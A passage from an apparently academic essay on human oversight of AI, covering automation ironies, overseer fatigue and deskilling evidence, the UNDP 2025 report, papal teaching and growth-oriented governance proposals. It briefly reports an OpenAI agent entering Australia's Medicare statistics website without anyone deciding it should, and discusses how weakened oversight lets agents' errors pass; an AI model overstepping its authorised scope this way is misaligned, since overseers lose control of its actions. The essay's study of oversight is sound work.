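It was 0.418, on a scale from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no theme in common). Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical proportions, was 0.372. A gap this large would be very unlikely if the threads had been assigned to the two communities at random (*p* = 0.0005).

These figures measure differences in what the communities discussed, which are not quite the same as differences in what they meant by "human control". Shi and DiFranzo drew their evidence about meaning from reading the discussions. OpenClaw users wanted permissions, limits on what an agent could execute, and ways to undo mistakes. Moltbook users worried about whether to trust a post, who was responsible for it, and whether an agent deserved any authority.

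The reading is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The data cover about a week, and a single analyst assigned the themes, although a check with a different sorting method gave broadly similar results. The label "reliability" also fits poorly with the claim that Moltbook users cared mostly about legitimacy and trust. People who run software will also naturally discuss different problems from people who watch a social network.

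Even so, the difference matters for anyone drafting a rule such as Burnham's. Requiring permissions and an undo function would satisfy many OpenClaw users, but Moltbook readers would still not know who is responsible for an agent's posts.

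## How reliance on AI weakens the skills that oversight needs

Permissions and undo functions help only if someone notices that an agent has gone wrong and knows how to respond. People develop these skills by doing the work themselves, and they get much less practice once a machine does it.

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator watched, ready to take over. Bainbridge argued that better automation can make the operator's job harder.

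Manual skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may be a beginner again when the computer fails. Something unusual has probably happened by then, so the operator needs more skill than normal. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember what they use, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators of the first automated plants had once run them by hand, but Bainbridge reported a concern that later generations would never have those skills.

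Studies have found that even highly motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens. Requiring a written log doesn't help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Operators also have to judge the decisions of a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

Bainbridge suggested that operators of an automated plant run it by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. For failures too fast for any human response, Bainbridge wanted automatic protection. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought the plant should not be built.

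### The argument about AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this reasoning to people who use and oversee AI agents. Their argument has four steps:

1. Agents can go wrong in ways that tests before release and checks of the finished work both miss, so somebody has to oversee them while they run.
2. That person needs attention, critical judgment and skill in the task itself.
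3. Long use of AI wears these down. Constant requests for approval tire people until they stop reading what they approve. They also weigh evidence less often, and their skill in the task declines or never develops.
4. A duty to oversee can therefore undermine itself, because the work of overseeing weakens the abilities it requires.

Suppose a nurse has to approve an agent's changes to prescriptions. In her first week, she opens each patient's record and works out what she would have prescribed. Six months later, she reads only the agent's summary, which has nearly always been right, and approves the change. She still has the authority to refuse, but she is less likely to recognize a reason to.

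Mitchell and colleagues add that a tired nurse's quick approvals could make later agents harder to oversee. Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. If they count her approvals as successes, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make her even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, not as something observed.

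The argument depends mostly on the claim that long use of AI wears people down, which covers both fatigue and loss of skill. A tired nurse may recover after a day off, but one who has forgotten how two drugs interact needs retraining. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite also concerns people who *use* AI, so it is less informative about someone who oversees an agent in the morning and treats patients without it in the afternoon.

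### Experienced doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The centres switched the tool on or off by date, so the same doctors still worked without it on some days.

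Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before an AI tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

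An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre found the study particularly interesting because it indicated that AI "still spots more cancers overall", but warned of a problem if the people meant to oversee AI put less effort into their own decisions. The tool seemed to help in the later period, when doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, but they had found them in 28.4 percent without it before it was introduced.

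A before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the cause of the fall, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so hurried examinations could partly explain it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to colonoscopy with or without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, considers the result a signal that needs further testing.

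A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
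|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the tool. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before AI once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors.

The trial doesn't rule out skill loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors' odds ratio is 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3 to roughly 23 percent, which is almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss.

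Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. People may search less carefully while they are used to AI help, then recover once it is gone. If so, the Polish study found a temporary change in behaviour more than a lasting loss of skill. That would reassure a hospital that gives up its AI tool, but most hospitals will keep theirs, so their doctors will work under conditions closer to those in the Polish study.

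Other studies of colonoscopy are also fairly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe three years of observations by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the tool was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that result "a reassuring signal". *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it. The study looked back at only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

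### Learners who may never acquire the skill

Relying on AI can erode an expert's skills, and it may prevent a beginner from acquiring them at all. Researchers have tested this with randomised experiments, which are much better than observational studies at isolating a cause.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which Turkish high-school pupils were given access to GPT-4 during maths practice. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes nearly a thousand pupils and sessions that covered about 15 percent of the curriculum in each of three grades. Some pupils had an ordinary chat interface, others had an AI tutor that the researchers had instructed to give hints instead of solutions, and a control group had no AI.

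Pupils who used the ordinary AI interface did 48 percent better than the control group in practice but 17 percent worse in a later exam without AI. Pupils who used the hint-giving tutor did 127 percent better in practice, and their exam results were not detectably worse than the control group's. Unrestricted access therefore harmed learning in this setting. Hints may not remove the harm entirely, because a small deficit could have gone undetected.

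The second experiment is closer to oversight. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior software developers to learn Trio, a Python library they had not used before. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts. Shen and Tamkin chose these topics because people need them to check AI-written code.

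Developers who used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those who didn't, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use.

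| How participants used the assistant | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then worked to understand the code | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegated the coding | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 31 min | 24% |

Participants who used the assistant to understand the code did about as well as those who had no AI, or better. But the six patterns covered about 26 people, roughly four in each, and participants chose their own way of working, so the stronger programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz also came immediately after the tasks, so it could not show what the developers would know after a year, or whether those who delegated would have caught up in their next project.

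Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, gives a useful way to read such results. Let *K*₀ be what a person can do unaided before a period of AI use and *K*₁ what the same person can do unaided afterwards. Learning is then

Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀.

The quality of the work people produce *with* AI can rise while Δ*K* is zero or negative. An employer who looked only at finished work would have concluded that the Turkish pupils with the ordinary interface were doing very well.

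Fan's review also covers other studies, some of which found that AI weakened skills and some that it improved them. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, AI help reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower. But Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations among 211 people, and most of the gain remained a week later. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI system assessed and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

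Across these trials, people learned when they did the thinking themselves and the AI system explained or criticised. Fan considers this a strong candidate explanation, but not an established one, because no trial randomised how much thinking people did. Fan also concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is weakening skills across the population. Companies have records of millions of conversations but do not know what their users can do unaided. Experiments measure this, but only in small groups over short periods.

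None of these experiments tested AI agents. The colonoscopy tool marks spots on a screen, and the tutors and the coding assistant answer when someone asks. Agents take over more of the task, so their users probably get even less practice, but this is an inference from the studies.

### Keeping overseers competent

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to share the work of protecting overseers. The table groups their main proposals by the ability each would mostly protect.

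| Ability | Design features | Workplace rules |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Group related actions for review; let software check whatever needs no judgment | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts |
| Judgment | Ask overseers for their own view before they see the agent's; ask what evidence would change their mind | Training in typical AI errors; no targets that reward quick approval |
| Task skill | Let people choose whether and when to see the AI's answer | Regular work without AI; retraining for experts |

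The proposals fit the evidence reasonably well. A nurse who writes down her own choice of dose before seeing the agent's suggestion has to do the thinking that helped people learn in the experiments. Regular work without AI is a modern form of Bainbridge's short period of manual control. But the Polish doctors had many AI-free days and still found fewer adenomas, so such days may need feedback or training as well.

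Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output. An overseer who misses them would get a break, a different task or more training. Bainbridge had advised against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. An employer could reduce that problem by telling staff afterwards which errors were planted. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that records of how quickly an overseer approves work and what she misses are a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could use them to appraise her.

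They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to assess, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The Norwegian trial gives the objection some support, at least for a narrow tool. The same paper also argues that clearer explanations will not be enough, because tired people rarely study them and they can be wrong.

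A harder objection to answer is that better-aligned agents will make overseers unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated agents that reliable, and that developers who train agents on the ratings of inattentive people will reward the wrong behaviour. Bainbridge argues that people are least prepared for failures that are rare. That is a reason for overseers to keep practising for as long as anyone relies on them, but it would no longer apply if a machine could handle its own failures more safely than any person.

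### Whose skills control requires

People who want meaningful human control therefore have a reason to protect skills even if they do not value human development for its own sake. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to be competent and trained, but a certificate from 2027 is weak evidence of what someone can do in 2030. Sánchez suggests evaluating audits of clinicians' unaided performance as a safety measure. The same idea could apply to recruiters, or to programmers who approve an agent's code. Anthropic links programmers' skills to oversight in its summary of the coding trial, saying that people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings.

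The skill an overseer needs depends on what they have to do. A receptionist needs little training to halt an agent that books appointments, because the clinic can go back to the telephone. But a doctor whose AI tool fails during a colonoscopy must be skilled enough to finish the examination without it. An organisation can keep control with fewer experts where stopping the AI is safe and causes little disruption.

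Practicing without AI can also harm other people. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9 percent of patients before they had AI and 39.5 percent when they used it. If a hospital switched the tool off one day a week to keep such doctors in practice, and these figures held, they would find polyps in about eight fewer of every 100 patients they examined that day. The hospital would have to weigh those patients' health against its doctors' future ability to manage without the tool. Simulators would avoid this conflict for skills that people can learn on them.

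The argument from control is a reason to preserve skills only in the people who oversee a system, and only the skills they need for it. Nobody expects most of the Turkish pupils to supervise mathematical software, so the argument gives little reason to mind that they learned less. Future overseers will come from among today's pupils, but a country needs far fewer overseers than it has pupils. It could meet that need by training a small, excellent group while everyone else's maths declined. Similarly, the clinic could keep its nurse fully practised while the woman with diabetes forgets how to manage her own condition.

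Bainbridge describes an automated plant where night-shift operators took manual control unless managers stayed to watch them. She called monitoring the automated process a very boring but very responsible job, with no chance to acquire or maintain the skills it demanded. The boredom matters for control because it leads to mistakes. Someone concerned with human development would object to the job even if the plant never failed, because the operators have lost work in which they could use their abilities.

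People can also benefit from less oversight. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop whose participants considered human oversight necessary but not sufficient for agency. They noted that automating some tasks, even without human oversight, could increase agency by freeing time for better uses. For example, a teacher who no longer checks every automatically marked spelling test might spend the hour helping pupils understand their mistakes.

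A teacher might also use AI to replace her own work. FutureEd reported on an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Alp Sungu, a researcher on both this experiment and the earlier maths one, thinks teachers may be generating homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own, and that the quality suffers. A school could respond by training its teachers to check AI-written worksheets, but it would have to test the pupils to find out whether they were better off.

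## Human development as the goal: the UN's 2025 report and the Pope's 2026 encyclical

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published Human Development Reports since 1990 to study whether people in each country are better off. It devoted the 2025 edition to AI. A year later, Pope Leo XIV issued an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, on the same subject. UNDP and the Catholic Church start from very different beliefs, but both judge a technology by how it affects the people who live with it.

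### Choices and abilities

In the foreword to UNDP's *A matter of choice* (2025), Achim Steiner, then head of UNDP, states the report's main claim, that AI's impact depends on decisions about its design, development and deployment. He reasons that people determine which technologies succeed and whom they serve, and he rejects predictions, whether hopeful or gloomy, that treat the future as a product of the technology alone. UNDP adds in the summary that development now depends less on what AI can do than on people's imagination in reshaping economies and societies.

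The experiment with Turkish pupils supports the first part of this claim, because whether GPT-4 measurably harmed their learning depended on how the researchers set it up. The comparison is harder to defend, because AI's abilities also determine which choices people have, such as which screening tools a health ministry can adopt.

People's choices also matter only while people can make them. When an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics website, nobody at the company had decided that it should. People had decided to run the agent without the usual safeguards, as Steiner could point out, but they did not choose the result. UNDP's claim therefore assumes a good deal of human control, even though control is not UNDP's proposed goal.

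UNDP treats choosing as both a part of human development (a final goal) and a means to it (an instrumental goal). A woman who learns to manage her diabetes with an AI system's help may become healthier. She also runs more of her own life, which would count as a gain even if her blood sugar stayed the same.

The report appeared when development was already slowing. Steiner writes that decades of progress in UNDP's main index have "flatlined", though according to GIPI's *Human development progress slows to a 35-year low* (2025), UNDP still projected a rise, the smallest since 1990 outside the crisis years of 2020 and 2021. Steiner warns against expecting AI alone to restart progress, because he thinks the main obstacles are social and political.

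### How AI can strengthen or subvert agency

Human agency is central to the report. UNDP holds that AI can enhance or subvert it, depending on context and on people's choices at different stages of life. It also warns that people lose agency when they believe the hype about AI, and that hype can worsen exclusion and harm sustainability.

The same software could expand or reduce a farmer's choices. *'Alarming' slowdown in human development* (Global Issues, 2025) quotes the hope that AI will bring new knowledge and skills to people such as farmers and small business owners. Suppose a farmer asks an AI adviser about maize and beans. It explains what each would need from her soil and what each might earn, and she picks beans, an option she previously knew too little about to consider. The next year, her bank lends only to farmers who follow the adviser's recommendation. She plants beans again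 and earns the same money, but she no longer gets to choose the crop herself.

Hype could do harm in the same district even if the adviser had no faults. If officials believe the adviser has made human experts unnecessary, they may close the local advisory office. Farmers who have no phone or who speak a language the adviser handles badly would then have fewer opportunities than they had before it was introduced.

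Human oversight would not necessarily prevent either outcome. The bank could assign a competent employee to check every recommendation and stop the system when it made mistakes. Her work would protect the quality of the advice, but the farmer still could not refuse it.

### Three recommendations

IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI’s Potential to Reignite Development* lists the three areas for action that UNDP recommends in the report. The first is a "complementary" economy, in which people work with AI rather than compete against it. Steiner's reason is that people are more than the tasks they perform. He would judge AI less by how closely it imitates people than by what people and machines can do together because they differ. A tool that marks suspicious spots during a colonoscopy seems a good example, since the doctor still guides the camera and decides what to remove. But if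 doctors search less carefully once they are used to the marks, the tool has started to replace a skill it was supposed to complement. Whether a tool complements people therefore depends partly on what they can still do after using it for a while.

Second, UNDP wants "innovation with intent", which means building human agency into every stage of an AI system's life, from design to deployment. This resembles the life-cycle view of control over weapons, but a military planner wants the commander's judgment to govern what the weapon does. UNDP's concern is broader and includes whether the people who use or encounter a system can act on their own goals. If the developers of the farmer's adviser gave the bank an excellent stop button, they would meet only the demand for human control. They could meet both demands by making the adviser's reasoning visible and letting the farmer reject its advice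 without a penalty.

The third recommendation is to invest in "capabilities that count" by modernising education and health systems. Unlike the other two, it does not depend on what AI companies do, and much of it would be worthwhile even if AI disappointed. It also covers every pupil, not only those who will later oversee AI systems and whose skills matter for human control.

These recommendations are harder to enforce than the EU's oversight duties because there is no agreed threshold for what counts as "complementary". Before enforcing them, governments would have to turn them into narrower rules, such as a right to refuse an AI system's advice without losing a loan.

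### What people told UNDP they expected

UNDP also commissioned a global survey on AI. IISD reports that only 13 percent of respondents feared AI would lead to job losses. In countries with low or medium levels of human development, 70 percent expected it to make them more productive, and about two-thirds expected to use it in education, health or work within a year.

The answers show that many people in poorer countries want to take part in the change, which can help a government decide whether to invest in internet access or training. They are weaker evidence of AI's effects. A respondent may expect to use AI at work because she hopes to learn from it or because her employer will insist. The survey counts her among the two-thirds either way, although only the first case clearly adds to her freedom. Expectations also depend on what people have heard, and UNDP warns about hype.

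Researchers could separate these cases by asking the same people again a year later what they can now do without help, what they can refuse, and what they have stopped doing. The answers would be much better evidence about capabilities than a forecast is.

### The Human Development Index

UNDP's best-known measure is the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines health, education and income. The economist Mahbub ul Haq launched it in 1990, with help from Amartya Sen, as an alternative to national income as a measure of development. Each component is scored from 0 to 1.

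- **Health** (*H*) is life expectancy at birth on a scale from 20 years to 85.
- **Education** (*E*) is the average of two ratios: the years of schooling a child can expect, divided by 18, and the years that adults have completed, divided by 15.
- **Income** (*I*) is the logarithm of national income per person on a scale from $100 to $75,000, adjusted for prices. The logarithm makes an extra $1,000 count for more in a poor country than in a rich one.

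The HDI is the geometric mean of the three:

HDI = (*H* × *E* × *I*)^(1/3).

A country with a life expectancy of 72 years has a health index of (72 − 20)/65 = 0.80. If its education index is 0.70 and its income index is 0.75, which corresponds to about $14,300 per person, the product of the three indices is 0.42, and the cube root of that is about 0.749.

An ordinary average would give almost the same result, 0.750. The two methods differ more when a country's results are uneven. Indices of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.75 also average 0.750, but their geometric mean is about 0.732. UNDP switched to the geometric mean in 2010 so that a country can't fully make up for poor schooling with high income.

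The HDI is much too coarse to show the effect of one autonomous system. Suppose the country has 10 million inhabitants, and an AI agent that manages care for 50,000 people with diabetes adds a full year to each patient's life. Averaged over the whole population, the gain is roughly 0.005 years, or less than two days, per person. The health index would rise by 0.005/65, from 0.80 to about 0.80008, and the HDI by about 0.000024. UNDP publishes the index to three decimal places, so the gain is about a fortieth of the smallest difference between published values. Life expectancy across the entire country would have to increase by about two and a half months to raise the HDI by 0.001 through health alone.

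Even an increase of that size could have other causes. In the same year the country might have opened hospitals, had a mild flu season or taxed cigarettes. To measure the agent's effect, an evaluator would need to compare its patients with similar people who did not use it.

The HDI also leaves out important effects of AI. Its education component counts years of schooling, so the Turkish pupils who did worse in their exam would have added as much to it as those who did not. It also has no component for political freedom, so the dictatorship that Nguyen imagines, with its obedient surveillance machines, could score highly if its people had long lives, many years of schooling and high incomes. And because the HDI is an average, it can rise while one group loses ground, although UNDP publishes a separate version that adjusts for inequality. These limits are reasonable for an index that compares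 countries, but they mean that a government that adopted UNDP's goal could not use the HDI to tell whether a particular AI agent serves it.

### Who is "we"?

*The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) summarises a critique by Juan Grigera, who studies technological change and development at King's College London. Grigera doubts that the choices UNDP describes are open to most people. He credits UNDP with rejecting the idea that technology arrives and remakes the world regardless of what people want, but he objects to the report's use of the word "we". It implies that humanity decides together, when a worker dismissed by an algorithm, a citizen under automated surveillance and a civilian in a place where AI picks the targets have no part in the decision.

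The concentration of ownership in the industry supports this objection. According to figures the report itself cites, one company makes 92 percent of the chips that train AI, and three providers hold 67 percent of cloud computing. Grigera adds that the United States and China account for 88 percent of relevant foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. Fewer than 20 corporations have produced almost every notable model since 2014. Workers in the Global South do most of the labelling of training data but receive a small share of the money.

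Grigera also analysed the report's language and found that "AI" appears about ten times a page and is the grammatical subject about twice a page, whereas the firms behind it get passing mentions at most. In Steiner's foreword, likewise, AI "surges forward" and "promises to redefine our future", and no company appears by name. Counting subjects is a crude test, though, because a sentence with AI as its subject can make the opposite point, as the foreword's "AI does not act independently of us" does. The absence of companies is better evidence for Grigera's argument.

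His criticism of "augmentation", the report's word for AI that helps people rather than replaces them, matters more for judging particular systems. Some augmentation gives workers more discretion, as when an architect uses generative software to test designs, but much of it gives them less. A council officer who used to write replies to residents may end up approving machine-written ones. An employer could describe both as people working with AI, so UNDP's complementary economy needs a test of who makes the decisions. The officer's approval keeps a human in the loop, so the arrangement can satisfy a simple oversight rule, but it fails as human development because she no longer does the part of the work that requires judgment.

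Radiology is the report's leading example of augmentation. Grigera accepts that demand for radiologists has held up, but he attributes this to limits on training places and to staff shortages, not to AI creating work. He cites a study in which burnout was higher among radiologists who used AI. That doesn't establish that AI caused it, since overworked departments may be the first to buy such tools. He argues more persuasively that in low-income countries, software that reads cancer scans is of little use without scanners, maintenance and staff who can take a usable image. The capability approach calls these conversion factors, and it is odd that a report on human development neglects them.

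He is also cautious about productivity, which 70 percent of respondents in less developed countries expected AI to improve. A 2026 review by the International Labour Organization found reliable gains mostly in controlled experiments on well-defined tasks, and no detectable effect yet on whole economies.

UNDP has a partial answer. Steiner acknowledges that people have unequal power. He compares AI to a mirror that reflects and amplifies a society's inequalities, and warns that AI will entrench them unless people deal with them first. Global Issues reports that UNDP also wants stronger international cooperation on AI governance and closer alignment between private innovation and public goals. If governments achieved both, the farmer and the council officer might gain some influence through the public institutions that represent them.

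But someone must be able to insist on alignment with public goals when a company's interests differ. A small country that rents its computing from one of three foreign providers is in a weak position to do so. Grigera warns that hopeful talk of choice could even steer development funds towards the companies that narrow everyone else's options. A government could reduce that risk by attaching conditions to the money, such as the right to change suppliers, access to records, and a way for the people affected to challenge a decision. These conditions are forms of public control over companies. Grigera's criticism is compatible with human development as a goal, but it shows that people need power over those who build and run the systems in order to pursue it.

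### *Magnifica Humanitas* and the Church's older teaching

The Catholic Church has argued about technology and the power of employers since the industrial age. Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on the condition of factory workers. The 1891 encyclical defended private property but also insisted on a wage that could support a worker and on workers' right to form associations. The *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Two days after his election in May 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals he had chosen his name partly because AI was bringing another industrial revolution, with new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

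Earlier popes and Vatican departments had taken positions on development, work and autonomous weapons. These positions are evidence of the starting point of *Magnifica Humanitas*, but they don't establish the demands in it, because a new encyclical can extend or reword them.

The Church calls its broader goal *integral human development*. The classic statement of this idea is in *Populorum Progressio* (1967), Paul VI's encyclical on poor countries. He argued that development is more than economic growth and must benefit every person and the whole person. Progress does not meet this standard if it leaves some people behind, or if it makes people richer while their minds, relationships or spiritual lives suffer.

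Paul VI described a movement from less human conditions to more human ones. It begins with escaping misery, having enough to live on, and growing in knowledge and culture. It continues with respect for other people's dignity, cooperation for the common good and the desire for peace, and ends with the recognition of God, faith and love. Sen, Nussbaum and UNDP could agree with most of what comes before the recognition of God.

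Paul VI taught that each person has a calling from God and therefore a duty to develop, whereas the capability approach protects a person's freedom not to use an opportunity. If the woman with diabetes gladly left everything to an AI agent and stopped learning about her condition, a follower of Paul VI could think she was neglecting her duty to herself and to God. That would not by itself justify forcing her to do otherwise, because Paul VI also wanted people to direct their own lives freely.

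### Work, learning and judgment

John Paul II applied this view of the person to machines in *Laborem Exercens* (1981). He argued that what work does for the worker matters more than what it produces. He considered technology an ally when it makes work easier and better, but thought it can become almost an enemy when it takes away a worker's satisfaction, creativity and responsibility. By this standard, the council officer's job has become worse even if residents receive quicker and clearer replies.

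*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from two Vatican departments under Pope Francis, makes similar arguments about current systems. It warns that AI can deprive workers of skills, subject them to automated surveillance and confine them to repetitive tasks. It also warns that heavy use in education could leave students less able to do things for themselves, a concern that the experiments on learning give some support. But it says AI can also help students by giving them individual support and immediate feedback.

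On judgment, the note says that people are responsible for the decisions they make with AI, and it calls for accountability at every stage. This is close to the tracing condition, but the Vatican's further reason is that only people are moral agents, with a conscience and the freedom to follow it, so only they can be responsible.

### A limit on killing

The Vatican's position on autonomous weapons is firmer. Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". He called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, starting with a commitment to greater and "proper human control". In his message for the World Day of Peace that year, he had asked for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" of weapon systems. Each statement uses part of the diplomats' phrase "meaningful human control", but neither uses the whole phrase.

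Francis's wording would rule out some weapons that the diplomats' phrase might allow on the more permissive life-cycle view. His sentence is about the choice to kill, and a drone that selects which person to attack seems to make that choice, however carefully people tested it. A defender of such drones could answer that the commander made the choice and the machine only carried it out. That is plausible for a missile aimed at one ship, but much less so for a drone that searches a valley for six hours.

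The two goals fit together in this teaching because control has different roles in war and in ordinary life. In war, control is a limit on states, which may not give a machine the choice to kill, even to save lives overall. In ordinary life, it is closer to a part of development. Francis told the G7 that taking away people's ability to decide about themselves and their lives would condemn humanity to a future without hope, and that human dignity depends on proper human control over the choices of AI programs. His concern was with everyone who lives with AI, not only trained overseers, so it would cover a farmer whose bank chooses her crop.

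### Which reasons depend on religion

People with no religion can accept much of this argument. They can object to the council officer's new job because it is dull and wastes her abilities, or want a named person to answer for a decision because the people it harms need an explanation and compensation. UNDP also shares the demand that progress reach every person.

The duty to develop is harder to justify without a God who calls people to it. A person who wastes her talents may be unwise, but it is less clear whom she has wronged. The final steps of Paul VI's list also require faith, so a government that serves citizens of many beliefs could not adopt them as policy. It could protect the freedom to pursue them, in line with Nussbaum's approach.

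Human dignity is the most difficult case. *Antiqua et Nova* grounds it in the belief that God created people in his image, and concludes that a person's worth does not depend on skills, intelligence or success. The Church therefore has a clear reply to anyone who fears that machines will make people worthless by outperforming them. Steiner similarly writes that people are more than the sum of their tasks, but his claim does not depend on belief in a creator. Secular philosophers have also defended equal dignity, though they disagree about what it rests on, especially for people with severe cognitive disabilities.

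Whether better AI would weaken the objection to machines killing people depends on the reason for the objection. Someone who objects because machines lack the capacity for moral judgment might stop objecting if they thought a future AI system could judge well. Better machines would make no difference to someone who objects because human life is sacred, or because nobody should be killed unless another human being has taken responsibility for the decision. The Church understands the sacredness of life in religious terms, but anyone can hold the view about responsibility, and many campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons already do.

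## Proposals to make people's growth the aim of AI governance

While UNDP and the Vatican consider whole societies, other writers apply a similar idea to the people who use and oversee AI systems, and want governance to improve what those people can do. No well-known work seems to name human development as the replacement for meaningful human control, though Xie and Cullen's *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) comes closest.

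A proposal about growth can replace control, widen it or add to it. In the earlier example of the clinic, a nurse must approve every change that an AI agent makes to a prescription. *Replacing* control would mean dropping the approval if people developed better without it. *Widening* control would mean keeping people in charge but also requiring, for instance, that the nurse's judgment improve with practice. *Adding* to control would mean leaving the approval as it is and setting a further goal beside it.

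### From control to cultivation

Xie and Cullen, of University College Dublin's medical school, argue that laws such as the EU's AI Act call for human oversight without treating it as an ability that people have to develop. This is a little unfair to the Act, which requires overseers of high-risk systems to be trained and competent. But most people encounter AI in other settings, such as social media feeds, where nobody has the job of overseeing it.

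Their answer is *well-being efficacy*, which they define as the capacity to preserve "agency, coherence, and ethical clarity" in complex and changing conditions. It has several parts:

- *Metacognitive awareness*: noticing how one is thinking and judging.
- *Epistemic vigilance*: checking claims and where they come from.
- *Systems thinking*: seeing connections and long-term consequences.
- *Shared responsibility*: caring about common well-being as well as one's own.

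For Xie and Cullen, human oversight is well-being efficacy applied to technology. It includes restraint, because people bring their own desires and fears to AI systems and some of what they ask for is harmful. Suppose a manager asks an agent to predict which employees will fall ill next year. An overseer in the usual sense would check whether the predictions were accurate and whether she could stop the agent. An overseer with well-being efficacy would also ask whether the manager should want the list. This question is the most original part of the proposal, because most accounts of control are more about whether a machine responds to people's reasons than about whether people examine those reasons first.

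Xie and Cullen would rely mainly on education to foster people's growth. Schools would teach pupils how digital systems shape what they see and do, and how to question a source's credibility and motives. Training for doctors, teachers and public officials would combine AI literacy with ethical reasoning, through realistic scenarios and group deliberation. Adults would continue learning throughout their lives. Xie and Cullen also give a role to employers, who could offer reflective training, and to public bodies such as citizen observatories. They admit that few programmes teach oversight explicitly, and suggest building on existing lessons in critical thinking, media literacy and ethics.

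They expect this to be cheaper and more durable than audits and rules that need constant revision, but they give no cost figures. It would also be slow. A child who starts school at six in 2027 will turn 18 in 2039, and somebody has to oversee AI agents until then.

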